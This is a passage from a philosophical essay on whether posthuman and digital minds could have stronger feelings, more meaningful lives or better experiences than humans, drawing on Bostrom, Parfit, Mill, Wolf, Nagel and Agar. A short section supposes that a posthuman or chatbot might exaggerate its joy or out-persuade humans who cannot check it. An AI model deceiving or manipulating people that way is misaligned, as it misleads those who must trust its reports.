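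The philosopher Tatjana Višak accepts something close to this for animals. She understands welfare as self-fulfilment and concludes that a maximally well-off squirrel fares as well as a maximally well-off human. That could be true even if the squirrel's pleasures were much weaker than ours. *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, a review of her book, says she needs to address intensity more fully. It cites research suggesting that intellectual complexity has mixed effects on how strongly an animal can feel, while emotional complexity seems to widen the range.

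The idea that different minds have equal maximums of pleasure and suffering is hard to believe when we consider changes to a single brain. If two people have identical brains, and one takes a drug that permanently halves the strength of everything she feels, her best day will now be worse than the other's. If their best days were still equal, the drug would not have made hers any worse, yet she remembers how much better they used to be.

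A commenter on the Arb Research post also raised a mathematical problem. Suppose that Ann's worst suffering is 20 times as strong as her greatest pleasure, and Ben's is 40 times as strong as his. Ann and Ben can't be equal in both greatest pleasure and worst suffering. If their greatest pleasures are equal, Ben's worst suffering is twice as strong as Ann's, and if their worst sufferings are equal, Ann's greatest pleasure is twice as strong as Ben's. The post's author conceded that this probably refutes the simple version of the idea.

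The commenter suggested comparing two minds through a chain of small changes that would turn one brain into the other. *Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons* shows why this works only for minds that are fairly similar. Suppose that one change makes an experience between 1 and 4 units more unpleasant, and the next makes it between 1 and 3 units less unpleasant. The combined effect is somewhere between 2 units less unpleasant and 3 units more. After another pair of changes like these, it is somewhere between 4 units less and 6 units more, and nobody can say whether the experience has become better or worse.

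The example of the ten fast copies therefore makes most sense if they are emulations of a human whose feelings engineers have strengthened. It might then be possible to estimate that they feel between 3 and 30 times as strongly as the original, which would put the total between 30,000 and 300,000. For a machine that shares no ancestry or design with us, there may be no correct figure, in which case even saying that its feelings are as strong as ours would be meaningless.

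### The utility monster

These comparisons matter because some moral theories judge actions by adding up everyone's well-being. Utilitarians, for example, believe the right thing to do is whatever produces the most well-being in total. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from every sacrifice than other people lose. Utilitarianism implies that we should all let the monster eat us, which Nozick thought was unacceptable and counted against the theory. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life, but noted that a large enough population could produce the same result. In the example, ten emulations that felt no more strongly than humans would still have 10,000 times as much pleasure as one human.

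AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* warns that a utilitarian could end up giving every resource to blissful machines and none to humans. People who reject utilitarianism would also face difficult choices. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Someone who wanted to share energy fairly would have to explain why the human should get that energy.

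Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the machines everything. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, the compromise might also suit humans, since their 0.01% would be a hundred times everything people produce today. The proposal depends on that growth and on the machines keeping the agreement.

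Sharing resources equally between individuals doesn't avoid the problem. Schwitzgebel's *Strange Intelligence* describes a counterpart to the utility monster, the "fission-fusion monster", which can divide and merge at will. If a government paid everyone the same income, such a being could split into a thousand people on payday, collect a thousand payments and then merge back into one.

Extreme suffering is a simpler case, because people who disagree about whether to create blissful machines can agree not to create tormented ones. Humans can flourish without any mind having a superhumanly bad life, so Shulman and Bostrom want any compromise to include measures against such lives, even if they leave humans somewhat worse off. We have a reason not to cause a machine's agony even if we don't know whether it is ten times or a thousand times as strong as ours.

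## Would such minds lead more meaningful lives?

In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a boulder up a hill for ever, and it rolls back down each time. In 1970 the philosopher Richard Taylor imagined the gods taking pity on him and giving him a substance that makes him love pushing boulders. He would then be happy, but people disagree about whether his life would have become meaningful or he would merely have stopped noticing that it isn't. An engineer could do the same to a digital mind, so a mind that felt far more pleasure than ours might still have a pointless life.

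Most philosophers who write about meaning in life think it is good for its own sake and comes in degrees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007). They distinguish it from happiness, since people can gain meaning by giving up comfort to help others. They also distinguish it from moral goodness, since becoming an excellent dancer can add meaning to a life without making the dancer a better person.

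### Loving something worth loving

Subjectivists think that meaning depends on a person's own attitudes. Harry Frankfurt, for example, held that people's lives are meaningful to the extent that they care about or love something. On this view, the altered Sisyphus has a meaningful life, and a simple mind that loves collecting string and has plenty of it may have a more meaningful life than a posthuman that runs a galaxy without much enthusiasm. Greater capacity makes a life more meaningful only if it lets a mind care more, or achieve more of what it cares about.

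Critics reply that some things aren't worth caring about. Charles Taylor's example is a person who succeeds in keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on their head. A few subjectivists accept that this could make a life meaningful, but most look for a way to avoid this conclusion.

Objectivists think that some activities are worthwhile whether or not anyone cares about them. Thaddeus Metz holds, roughly, that people gain meaning by using their reason exceptionally well on things that underlie much else in human existence. His view explains why the lives of Albert Einstein and Nelson Mandela seem so meaningful. It also suggests that a mind far better at reasoning than Einstein's could have a more meaningful life than he did, if it applied its reason to something important.

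Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, combines the two approaches. She thinks meaning comes from loving things that are worthy of love and engaging with them in a positive way. On her view, the string collector's life lacks meaning because string isn't worth a lifetime's devotion. The life of a charity worker who is bored by her work and feels no connection to it lacks meaning too. Metz would say that the charity worker's life has some meaning and would have more if she took pride in her work.

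On Wolf's account, a machine that cured malaria but felt nothing and cared about nothing would get no meaning from doing so. On theories that count only good results, its existence would be extremely meaningful. That seems wrong to me, since we don't usually think that penicillin has a meaningful existence. If those theories are wrong, how meaningful a machine's life could be depends partly on whether it can care about anything, which we can't infer from its intelligence alone.

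Wolf's account fits the examples best. It implies that greater capacity gives a mind access to more things worth loving but doesn't make the mind love them, and a meaningful life needs both.

### What greater capacity could add

Greater capacity would make larger projects possible. James Murray became editor of the *Oxford English Dictionary* in 1879 and died in 1915, when he and his colleagues had reached the letter T. The dictionary was not complete until 1928. Somebody who lived for a thousand years could have finished it and then compiled dictionaries of other languages. Leaving the dictionary unfinished hardly made Murray's life meaningless, but he would surely have liked to complete it.

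A more capable mind could also understand more of what it loved. A physicist gets far more from the idea of curved spacetime than a nine-year-old does, and a posthuman might see connections that no physicist can. Friends who could remember everything they had told each other and follow each other's thoughts more closely might have a better friendship than any of ours. But perhaps this would be true only if they could still hurt or lose each other.

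In other cases, capacity makes little difference. If two people each rescue a child from a burning building, the rescue doesn't add more meaning to the cleverer one's life. Some philosophers think that being loved, or even resting, can give a life meaning, and neither requires much intelligence. *Meaningfulness and kinds of normative reasons* (2012) mentions the Japanese idea of *ikigai*, roughly a reason for being, which doesn't emphasize achievement.

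Greater capacity can even reduce the difference one individual makes, when many others share it. If a biologist finds a cure ten years before anyone else would have, she saves everyone who would have died in those ten years. A posthuman may be a far better scientist, but if it finds a cure only an hour before one of its million equally brilliant colleagues would have, it saves only the patients who would have died in that hour.

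Robert Nozick's account of meaning raises a different problem for very large minds. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he argued that people find meaning by connecting with something valuable beyond their own limits. A man who cares only about himself might gain meaning by raising a child or joining a political movement. But we can then ask what gives the movement its meaning, and ask the same of each further answer. Nozick thought these questions could stop only at something with no limits. Connections with limited things give us limited meaning, he wrote, and "We may thirst for more." He later allowed that the questions could also stop at something valuable in its own right, such as a thing of beauty.

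A future mind could connect with far more than we can, but it might also absorb what it would otherwise have connected with. Suppose everyone on Earth merged into a single mind, as in Stapledon's novel. Before the merger, a woman could transcend her limits by caring for a neighbour. Afterwards, both would be part of the same mind, which would have to look beyond Earth for anyone else to care about. It might connect with mathematics or the stars, but it could be rather lonely.

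### Stepping back further

In "The Absurd" (1971), Thomas Nagel argued that human lives are absurd because we take our careers, quarrels and appearance very seriously, yet can always step back and wonder whether any of it matters. We can question any justification we find in the same way. A mouse's life is not absurd, because a mouse can't see that it is only a mouse. If it could, its life would become absurd, since it would still have to live as one.

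A posthuman might be able to step back from its own life much further than we can. It might compare its ambitions with those of a billion other minds, and remember how many of its own earlier ambitions had come to seem silly. If the ability to step back makes a human life more absurd than a mouse's, it might make a posthuman life more absurd still.

I doubt that absurdity keeps increasing in this way. A person who can ask whether anything matters can already doubt everything, and seeing more galaxies doesn't make the doubt stronger. Nagel rejected the idea that our lives are absurd because we are small or short-lived. If a life of seventy years is absurd, he thought, an eternal one might be infinitely absurd. He considered absurdity a result of our most advanced abilities, and recommended living with it ironically instead of despairing. A posthuman with control over its own mind could stop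 asking whether anything matters, but that would make it more like a mouse, which can't ask the question.

David Benatar is more pessimistic, because he thinks our tiny effect on the universe makes our lives matter less. By his standard, future minds could do better than we do, but by less than one might expect. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute interview about his book of the same name, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that some stars in our galaxy will still be burning in about ten trillion years. A mind that lived for a million years would exist for only a ten-millionth of that time.

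### Running out of reasons to go on

Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, has taken an elixir that has kept her aged 42 for 300 years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. When the elixir wears off, she refuses to take any more, and dies. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams argued that any human who lived long enough would end up like her.

Williams distinguished desires that assume we will be alive from "categorical" desires, which give us a reason to stay alive. Most people want a comfortable bed if they are going to live, but few would go on living just to have one. A novelist who wants to finish her book has a reason to live until she does. If Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually satisfy or give up all her categorical desires, and everything that can happen to a woman like her will have happened. If her character keeps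 changing, she will keep finding new desires, but the woman who has them may be so different that Elina has no reason now to want that woman's life.

Fischer, like many others, replies that an endless life needn't become boring, because people can enjoy some pleasures again and again. Bostrom gives the example of a good cup of tea. The world may contain only so many profound truths that a human can grasp, but "you can always put another kettle on." Tea might keep Elina content, but it probably doesn't give anyone a categorical desire.

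Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, which is that some people with unusual minds might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. A posthuman might not need to bet, because it could give itself such a mind. Suppose Elina could take a second potion that made every song feel as fresh as it did the first time she sang it. She would no longer be bored, but she would be a little like the altered Sisyphus. If the potion worked by erasing her memories, she would also be like someone with dementia who keeps telling the same story.

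Greater intelligence could postpone boredom or bring it on sooner. Most children stop enjoying noughts and crosses once they realise that two careful players always draw. A posthuman might lose interest in chess for the same reason, but it could invent games too complicated for us. A mind that ran 1,000 times as fast as a human brain would also live through Elina's 342 years in about four months.

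Exact repetition is not much of a threat unless a life is endless. A mind with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself. But even a mind with just 1,000 on-off switches would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹. If it went through a trillion states per second for ten trillion years, it would reach only about 3 × 10³² of them. Most of those states might be equally dull, though, and a life can become boring without exact repetition, as Elina's did.

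### When nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do if technology solved all their practical problems. He supposes that artificial intelligence is safe, that society governs it well, that nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose, and that people can change their own minds and bodies as they like.

In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains Bostrom's distinction between "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the paid work, and "deep redundancy", in which nearly all effort is pointless. Under deep redundancy, tiny robots could exercise people's muscles while they slept, and brain editing could teach them a language without any study. According to Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom suggests that even parents might be unnecessary, because a machine could be such a good parent that people would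 slightly harm their children by looking after them themselves.

Bostrom offers five defences against emptiness. The first two are pleasure and what he calls experience texture, such as an appreciation of beauty or truth that makes the pleasure richer. The third is activity that people value for its own sake. The fourth is artificial purpose, which people already find in games. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole using only a golf club, so a robot that dropped it in by hand would not help.

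The last defence is that people want some things done by one another, not by machines. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom says that if a friend you care about wants you to do something yourself, you have a real purpose that no machine can fulfil for you. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech. A machine might write a better one, but the couple could be disappointed that their friend hadn't bothered. People might similarly want to honour their ancestors or keep up a tradition themselves.

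Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, finds some of this gimmicky. Someone could give you a reason to climb Everest by promising to be miserable unless you did, but the promise would exist only to give you a purpose. He also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict exactly how much each person would lift after a year of perfect training, a weightlifting contest would test little more than who had skipped training. He prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only briefly, which is to set aside places where the technology doesn't work and a climber who falls can die.

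I think the wedding speech is a better answer than the promise about Everest, because people already care who writes such speeches and nobody invented the custom just to give people something to do. But it's unclear how much of a life such purposes could fill, since a person can give only so many wedding speeches.

Bostrom acknowledges that life in his utopia would fall short on Metz's theory of meaning, which requires people to produce something of value. He asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good, and develops a theory that allows this. Hammerton finds the theory plausible, but points out that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh extra pleasure and beauty against lost meaning, which we would need to know before deciding whether the utopia was worth having.

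Deep redundancy is mainly a problem for people who live alongside something more capable than themselves. The machines in Bostrom's utopia would still be curing diseases and bringing up children. If they had experiences and loved their work, they might lead very meaningful lives on Wolf's account. The economist Robin Hanson complains in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* that Bostrom asks what creatures like us would do in such a world, when it is more interesting to ask what far more capable creatures would do. Even those creatures might run short of important work once they had solved every problem, but the cause would be their success, not their intelligence.

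### Values that nobody has thought of

Most of what Bostrom offers his utopians is familiar. He suggests that we hardly notice certain "quiet values" because urgent needs distract us, just as daylight hides the stars. But his examples, such as honouring ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape, already matter to many people.

Ord goes further in *The Precipice* (2020), writing that our descendants might discover "entirely new categories of value", which he compares to music that we "lack the ears to hear". He told Andy Fitch that our best experiences are already far better than everyday life and point to "whole new ranges of peaks". Those experiences give us some reason to expect better ones of the kinds we know, but they don't suggest that there are good things of an entirely different kind.

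Bostrom used a similar image in "Letter from Utopia" (2008). Lem also used it in *Solaris* to describe the vast structures the ocean produces. Nobody in the novel knows whether the structures are good, or even what they are for.

The comparison with music makes the unknown values sound more familiar than they might be. Humans can't hear a tune with notes around 40,000 hertz, but dividing every frequency by 64 lowers it six octaves to around 625 hertz, where anyone can hum it. A new category of value would be more like music itself to a species that had never had any than like this tune.

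Our distant ancestors were such a species. They had no music, jokes or mathematical proofs. If one of them had wondered whether there were kinds of good things that nobody had thought of, the correct answer would have been yes. So we can make sense of Ord's suggestion without being able to name an example. We have a general idea of value, as something there is good reason to want, protect or admire, and we can suppose that it applies to things we have no concept of. As with "flurg", we could refer to these values without understanding them.

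How likely the suggestion is depends on what counts as a category. If music is just another kind of beauty, then perhaps our ancestors already had the category, and posthumans might never find a new one. But if film and chess problems count as new categories, we have found several without changing our brains.

It is harder to say what would make an unknown thing valuable. If a thing is valuable whenever some mind cares about it, an engineer could easily produce a new value by building a mind that cared about 3,732 hairs. But then we have little reason to look forward to new values. Hanson expects future cultures to have very different values from ours, and points out that people in past civilisations wanted things that *Deep Utopia* hardly mentions, such as enjoying the laments of those they had conquered. We might find some future values just as unappealing.

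If values don't depend on what anyone cares about, posthumans could discover them as we discovered electrons, but they could also be mistaken about them. A posthuman's devotion to something would then be evidence, but not proof, that it was valuable.

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom adopts a middle position from David Lewis. Roughly, something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. This explains how something could be a value for present humans even though they would have to become posthuman to appreciate it. A deaf woman who gains her hearing and comes to love music would be a small-scale example.

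But Sisyphus also comes to love boulders, and he may be glad that he does. Few people would say the gods had shown him a value he had been missing. Hearing gives the woman access to something she can then judge for herself, whereas the gods' substance makes Sisyphus like what he already knew. With a posthuman value, we might not be able to tell which of these had happened, since the same change to the brain could both enable someone to experience a thing and make them love it.

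How people explain their new love may help us tell the two apart. The woman could tell her deaf friends that music comforts her when she is sad and that she likes guessing where a melody will go. They would learn something about why she values music, though not how it sounds. Sisyphus could tell us only that he likes pushing boulders. If posthumans could say no more than that about a new value, we would have little reason to think they had discovered one.

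## Who could judge whether such experiences are better than ours?

George Berkeley thought that an hour as an angel would make us loathe coming back, even to the brightest throne on earth. In a sermon from January 1708, when he was a young man at Trinity College Dublin, he similarly said that if God gave people new faculties and a taste of heaven, they would lose all interest in earthly things and long for the next life.

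Suppose a woman comes back from her hour as an angel and loathes the throne. She may have discovered a far better life. Or the hour may have spoiled her for ordinary life without being good for her, as heroin can. Her loathing would look the same to us in both cases.

### Asking people who have had both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that we judge which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have had both. If nearly all these competent judges prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more valuable. A contented pig that disagreed with Socrates about how to live would not be a competent judge, because it knows only its own pleasures. Crisp (2016), in *Theories of Well-being*, notes that Plato influenced Mill here. In the *Republic*, Socrates argues that philosophers are the best judges of pleasure because they have experienced the rewards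 of money and honour as well as those of learning, while people who live for money have never experienced those of learning.

Mill wanted to improve on Jeremy Bentham, who measured pleasures mainly by how long they last and how intense they are. BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces a story by Crisp that shows what is wrong with Bentham's method. An angel offers a soul in heaven a choice between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular, and will die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure will be like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

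If Haydn gets 1,000 units of pleasure a year, his 77-year life contains 77,000 units. An oyster that gets a hundredth of a unit a year would pass that total after 7.7 million years, so Bentham would have to recommend a longer oyster life than that to a soul choosing between the two. Crisp says some people accept this, but many would choose Haydn however long the oyster lived. Mill could agree with them, because he thought some pleasures are so high in quality that no amount of a lower pleasure can match them.

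Critics have long objected that if a pleasure is better because it is nobler, then pleasantness isn't the only thing that matters, and Mill has given up the theory he was defending. This is a problem for his theory of value but not for his test, because someone who has had two experiences can prefer one for being nobler, truer or more fun, and we can learn from that preference whatever the reason.

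The soul in the story isn't a competent judge, since it has been neither a composer nor an oyster. Readers have an opinion only because Crisp describes both lives in terms they understand. Most have enjoyed a warm bath and had at least a little of Haydn's success and good company. Nobody can yet describe a posthuman life in terms like these. If a posthuman's life is to ours as Haydn's is to the oyster's, we would be as badly placed to compare our lives with a posthuman's as the oyster is to compare its life with Haydn's.

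### A perfect judge

Since real judges are scarce, one option is to imagine an ideal one. Bostrom does this with a formula based on David Lewis's theory of value. Roughly, a thing is valuable for a person, A, exactly when she would value it if she reasoned flawlessly, had complete information and knew the thing fully from experience.

An example from Crisp shows why experience of the alternatives matters. An orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what the other two lives are like, so he stays. We can learn very little from his choice about which life would be best for him, and we may learn equally little from a present human's preference for human life.

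A perfectly informed judge can still have odd preferences. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and most wants to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. According to Crisp, some philosophers accept that if she is informed and not neurotic, counting grass is the best life for her. Anyone who finds that absurd should also doubt that a perfectly informed posthuman's choice is enough to make something good.

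The formula is also hard to apply to a posthuman experience. A can become acquainted with a mango by eating one, but she would need a different brain to become acquainted with an emotion that no human brain can produce. The formula doesn't specify how much of her outlook should survive that change. If all her present tastes survive, she may be unable to appreciate the emotion, but if they can change freely, she may, like Sisyphus coming to love his boulder, come to value anything at all.

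Bostrom admits that even the best judges alive fall short of perfect reason, information and acquaintance. He adds that even if everyone thought becoming posthuman was desirable, they could all be wrong. The formula defines a correct verdict, but we still have to rely on imperfect judges.

### How far experience helps

People who have lived a certain kind of life seem to know things about it that others miss. Bostrom cites a study in which researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much of their remaining time they would give up for excellent health. About 41% would give up none, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. The people who answered on the patients' behalf expected them to give up significantly more. Bostrom concedes that people close to death might judge the value of an extra year less well if they have an irrational fear of dying. Still, the study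 suggests that a life can seem much worse to others than it does to the person living it.

But people who have had both experiences can still judge them badly. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 men hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In a separate trial, the men did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which still hurt. Given a choice of which trial to repeat, 22 men chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. These men were competent judges by Mill's standard, and they had felt both pains within the past half hour or so. A posthuman would have to compare lives that were far less alike, perhaps after a gap of centuries.

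A new capacity may also take years to appreciate. Sidney Bradford, an Englishman who had been blind since infancy, gained his sight in his early fifties, when surgeons gave him new corneas. The psychologists Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace reported in 1963 that he was delighted at first but soon found the world drab, and that peeling paint upset him. In the evenings he sometimes didn't bother to turn on a light. He became depressed and died less than two years after the operation. Bradford had experienced both blindness and sight, but he was used to being blind and was still learning to see. If the first posthumans were miserable, the reason might only be that they were not yet used to their new capacities.

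Mill's judge must also still be able to enjoy both pleasures. Mill acknowledged that many people love poetry when young and become lazy later, but he argued that they choose the lower pleasure only after losing the capacity for the higher one. A posthuman could have the opposite problem and lose the capacity for human pleasures. Similarly, few adults can still enjoy hide-and-seek as they did at six, so they may not be fair judges of how good it was.

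Bostrom thinks that more refined tastes need not destroy simpler ones. Someone who learns to love Schoenberg's difficult music, he says, may still delight in folk songs and birdsong. Many music lovers do, but they enjoy both with the same kind of brain, and a posthuman's brain might be very different from ours. Bostrom also suggests that it helps someone remain the same person through an enhancement if she can still use her old capacities from time to time. This would help more with comparing the two kinds of experience, because a posthuman who could spend a month each year with her old mind would be a much better judge than one who had only memories of it.

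Even she could not have both lives fresh in mind at once. As a posthuman, she would remember human life but look back on it with posthuman tastes. During her human month, she might not remember what posthuman life was like, because a human brain may be unable to store such a memory.

### When the change produces the verdict

A change to a mind can also cause that mind to approve of the change. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but makes people want more of it every morning, and causes severe suffering if they don't take it. Someone who took it would always satisfy a strong daily desire, yet hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to start. Research on addiction suggests that the case isn't far-fetched. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems, so an addict can want a drug more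 and more while enjoying it less.

Berkeley nearly saw this problem in his own example. He warned in his sermon that people who had tasted heaven would no longer be free agents, because they would be driven to do or suffer anything for more. He meant this as praise, but we would describe a drug the same way to argue for banning it.

In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) points out that radically enhancing ourselves, or many of our fellow citizens, would change the standards by which people later judged the decision. Their approval therefore need not come from anything as crude as a craving. Posthumans might sincerely agree that becoming posthuman was the best thing that ever happened to them, as contented monks might about entering the monastery.

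How much such approval is worth depends on how often people would give it if the new life were worse. Suppose that we begin by giving a 50% chance that a posthuman life is better than ours, and that if it is better, 95% of those who try it will praise it. If the change also alters people's standards so much that 90% would praise a worse life, then hearing one person's praise raises the probability to only

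95 / (95 + 90) ≈ 51%.

If only 20% would praise a worse life, the same words raise it to

95 / (95 + 20) ≈ 83%.

In the first case, a complaint would be stronger evidence than praise. Only 5% of posthumans would complain about a better life and 10% about a worse one, so a single complaint would lower the probability that the new life is better from 50% to 33%. We should therefore pay particular attention to posthumans who regret the change.

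We could also look for signs that the change had bypassed people's judgment. Approval right after the procedure, before people had used their new capacities, would be worrying. We could be more reassured if people who acquired the same capacity by different methods came to value it for similar reasons, because the different methods would be less likely to all produce the same mistaken enthusiasm.

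### Whether to believe them

The discussion so far has assumed that the judges are honest, but a posthuman might exaggerate because it wants more company or works for a firm that sells the upgrade. Villagers who doubt the sage in Bostrom's story can climb the ridge and check whether the lakes are there, but humans can't check a posthuman's description of its joy. A posthuman would probably also be much better at persuading us than we are at noticing persuasion, so a convincing case would be weak evidence that its claims were true.

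A chatbot or an emulation could describe joy convincingly without feeling any. An enhanced human would be a more reliable witness, particularly one who rarely exaggerated before the enhancement and had nothing to gain from recommending it.

Posthumans' behavior could support their claim to prefer their new life. If they could easily return to human life and almost none did, we would have a reason to think they were telling the truth. This wouldn't show that their preference was uncorrupted, since addicts also often fail to give up their drug. Posthumans would also deserve more trust if they correctly reported many things we could check, such as facts about distant stars, though this wouldn't guarantee good judgment about how to live.

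### Evidence from gifted people

Until there are posthumans to ask, Bostrom relies on people near the top of the human range. He has the impression that gifted people are usually at least as keen as others to develop their gifts further. They are keen partly because money and fame go disproportionately to the very best. To set such rewards aside, Bostrom imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, paints and musical instruments. He predicts that the most musical prisoners would still work at least as hard on their music as the others did.

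He contrasts this with money. A hundred dollars matters far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but a little more musical ability doesn't seem to matter less to a fine musician than to a weak one. He thinks that if gains are still worth having at the top of the human range, it would be strange for their value to stop exactly there.

Bostrom again cautions that the desire may have come before the ability. The best musicians' enthusiasm would then be evidence of what kind of person becomes a musician, rather than of the value of musical ability.

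A lottery could help separate these explanations. A school with 100 free violin places and 200 applicants could choose the winners at random and ask all 200 every year how much they would give to play better. The two groups should be about equally keen at the start, so if the winners became keener than the losers as they improved, their ability would explain the difference. But we couldn't tell from the lottery whether the ability made them keener by teaching them what good playing is worth or by making the violin part of who they are.

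Even a clear result would be decent evidence only about gains within the human range, such as a slightly better ear for music. It would provide very little evidence about an emotion that nobody has felt.

### Would we recognise a better life?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic. He thinks that anyone who fully grasped a profoundly good future and lived in it would recognise it, however strange it was. They would find in it what had once moved them in love, joy or beauty, much as someone standing by a bonfire might recognise the heat of the ember that lit it.

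Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of picturing such a future. One is the concrete utopia, which is specific and easy to imagine. A friend of his, for example, hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. Carlsmith worries that such utopias are far too small. He borrows an example in which great apes discuss whether to evolve into humans and list plenty of bananas among the advantages. Humans can have all the bananas they want, but the apes have missed nearly everything that matters about being human. Berkeley made a similar complaint about people who picture heaven as green meadows and crystal streams.

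Sublime utopias avoid this mistake by emphasising how far the future exceeds our understanding, but they are hard to care about. Carlsmith concedes that "incomprehensibility drains content." A heaven that consists of union with God, in a way no finite mind can grasp, may be less childish than one where people see their families again, but it gives them much less to look forward to.

His solution is to start from the best moments of human lives and imagine going further in the same direction. Since these moments have happened, life can be at least that good. He thinks they are very unlikely to be the limit, because a human brain runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at a few hundred metres per second at most, and physics allows far more. This argument resembles the one from the size of the space of possible lives, and it has the same weakness. A faster or larger brain could have more experiences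 without having better ones.

Extrapolating from the best moments can also go wrong. A bath at 38°C is more pleasant than one at 30°C, but a bath at 60°C scalds. Someone who had only taken cool and warm baths could not predict this from the trend. Greater intensity might likewise improve experiences only up to a point and then make them worse, and so might greater rarity. We can use Carlsmith's method to decide where to look for better experiences, but not to determine how far the improvement continues.

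Carlsmith accepts that he could be wrong, and his best guess is that the reason would be the limits of our values. There may be vast unexplored kinds of experience, but humans may be unable to value things very different from what they have now.

### The case for local values

The philosopher Nicholas Agar believes something close to this. In *Thoughts about our species’ future*, Agar (2010) argues against radical enhancement, which means raising human abilities far above anything currently possible. He thinks it would generally be good for people to reach abilities close to those of today's best athletes or thinkers, but he objects to creating minds that dramatically exceed Albert Einstein's.

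Agar, in *Humanity's End*, defends species relativism, the view that members of one species may be right to value an experience that has no value for members of another. On this view, even if a posthuman were honest, clear-headed and well informed, its approval of its own experiences would give us no reason to become like it, because that approval would show only what is good for posthumans.

Some values do work this way. If your neighbours adore their daughter, and she is cleverer and kinder than yours, you still have no reason to swap, and neither family is mistaken in loving its own child. Agar's argument works only if human ways of living are more like a daughter than like a pair of spectacles, which almost anyone would exchange for a better pair.

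Bostrom considers a related objection, that it would be no better for a clover to turn into a rhododendron, since a thriving clover is already thriving as much as any plant can. He replies that a clover "needs" water only in the sense that a clock needs winding, whereas people have interests that depend partly on what they care about, and a person can care about becoming something else. His reply answers this objection but not the one about the daughter, whose parents care about her a great deal.

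Blackford agrees with Agar that no values have authority over us regardless of what we care about, but he doubts that values belong to species. Humans disagree deeply about how to live, and some are frustrated by human limits, so human values need not include staying human. Agar defines the human species as a population whose members can breed with one another, and Blackford points out that people who lived for centuries might go on having children with people who didn't. They would still be human by that definition, and Agar would still have the same worries about them, for example that they might become more afraid of death or less attached to the people they love now.

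Growing up is another problem for Agar's argument. A small child may be right to value a sandpit that adults find dull. If this difference meant that adults' approval of adult life gave children no reason to grow up, we would have to pity every child who did. Agar can answer that children and adults belong to the same species. But Bostrom asks us to suppose that humans had always matured into posthumans, and we would then regard failing to do so as a misfortune. If our judgment depends on how our species happens to mature, it is hard to see why that should determine which life is better.

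A more modest version of Agar's view survives these objections. Bostrom describes Mr Bloggs, who cares more about his wife's strong wish that he not become posthuman than about anything he could gain by it. Bloggs might admit that a posthuman's life was better than his and still be right to decline it. His reason comes from his marriage rather than his species, so it doesn't apply to everyone. But many people have commitments of this kind, and a competent judge of lives in general wouldn't know how much each commitment mattered.

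Evidence from enhanced people would support Carlsmith if those with very different backgrounds came to value similar things as their capacities grew, and could explain why to slightly less enhanced people. It would support Agar if their values diverged, or if they lost interest in their old friends and pursuits and could not name anything better that had replaced them.

Carlsmith, though, doesn't think approval at every step would be enough. If each of 100 upgrades preserved 99% of what someone cares about, she might endorse every one, but only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of her original concerns would remain at the end. Her original self might not recognise the result as good even after a full explanation.

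A better test would compare people who began as humans and became posthuman with people who began as posthumans and became human. If both groups preferred posthuman life, that would be good evidence that it was better by standards both kinds of mind share. If each group preferred the life it had started with, Agar would have a strong case. Both groups would need enough time to learn their second way of living, and two years, the time Sidney Bradford had with sight, would hardly be enough.

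## How should one choose when the outcome cannot be imagined?

Suppose a few people have already become posthuman and offer a woman the same change. They all praise it, but the change itself may be why they praise it. She can't try their life first, and she has to decide without being able to imagine what she would be accepting.

### Becoming a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that people cannot choose rationally in the usual way when they cannot imagine the outcome. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have a single chance to become a modern vampire. You would be undead, immortal, fast and strong, and would drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and relatives have all become vampires already, and when you ask them for advice, they tell you they love it.

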